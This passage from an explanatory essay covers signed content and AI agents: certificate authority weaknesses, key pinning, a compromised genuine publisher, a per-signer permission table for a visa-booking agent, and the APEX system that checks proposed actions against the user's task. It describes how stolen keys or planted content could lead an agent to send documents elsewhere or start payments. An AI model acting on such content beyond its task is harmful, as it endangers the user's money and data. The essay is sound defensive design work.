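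Somebody also has to decide which signers are acceptable. A developer who accepts any publisher with a valid certificate leaves that decision to the certificate authorities. Kim and colleagues found that Windows 10 came with code-signing roots from 14 authorities, any of which could certify any publisher. Attackers had obtained 27 of the certificates studied by deceiving an authority. There was no official list of code-signing certificates, so a company couldn't look up those issued in its name, as it can with website certificates.

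If the list of publishers is short, the developer can specify each publisher's key directly. This avoids relying on certificate authorities, but the developer has to update the list when a key changes. Ethersphere signed its clean release with a newly issued certificate, so a program that accepted only the old certificate would have rejected that release. An attacker can also announce a "new key", so the developer needs an independent way to confirm any change.

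The most serious objection is that a genuine signer can publish something harmful, through dishonesty, carelessness or a break-in. TanStack would have been on any sensible list of JavaScript publishers. Careful selection can't prevent this, but a developer can limit what the agent does with each signer's material. PolicyMaker, the 1996 system by Blaze and colleagues, already tied keys to particular actions in this way. For the visa agent, the rules might be:

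| Signer | What the agent may accept | What it must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The consulate | Current fees and opening hours | Instructions to send documents to a new address |
| The maker of the booking tool | Updates to that tool, after one day | New permissions, unless the user agrees |
| A travel magazine | Facts to quote, with the source | Anything that would start a payment |

Someone who stole the magazine's key could then plant a false story but not start a payment. They could still publish a false fee if they stole the consulate's key, so the traveller would also need a spending limit.

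Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, as with domain lists. Programs also need a sandbox, because a rule that a key may sign only the booking tool doesn't limit what the tool does once it runs. The TanStack malware began searching for passwords as soon as someone installed it.

Permissions for each signer also don't settle how the agent should handle the unsigned text it still has to read. *APEX* (2026) records each tool's outside effects in advance and compares the agent's proposed actions with what the user's task calls for. An agent that summarises a web page has to use untrusted text, so APEX doesn't reject an action just because it relies on such text. If the traveller asked only for the visa price, the agent could quote an unsigned page, but making a payment would go beyond the task even if the consulate had signed the payment request.
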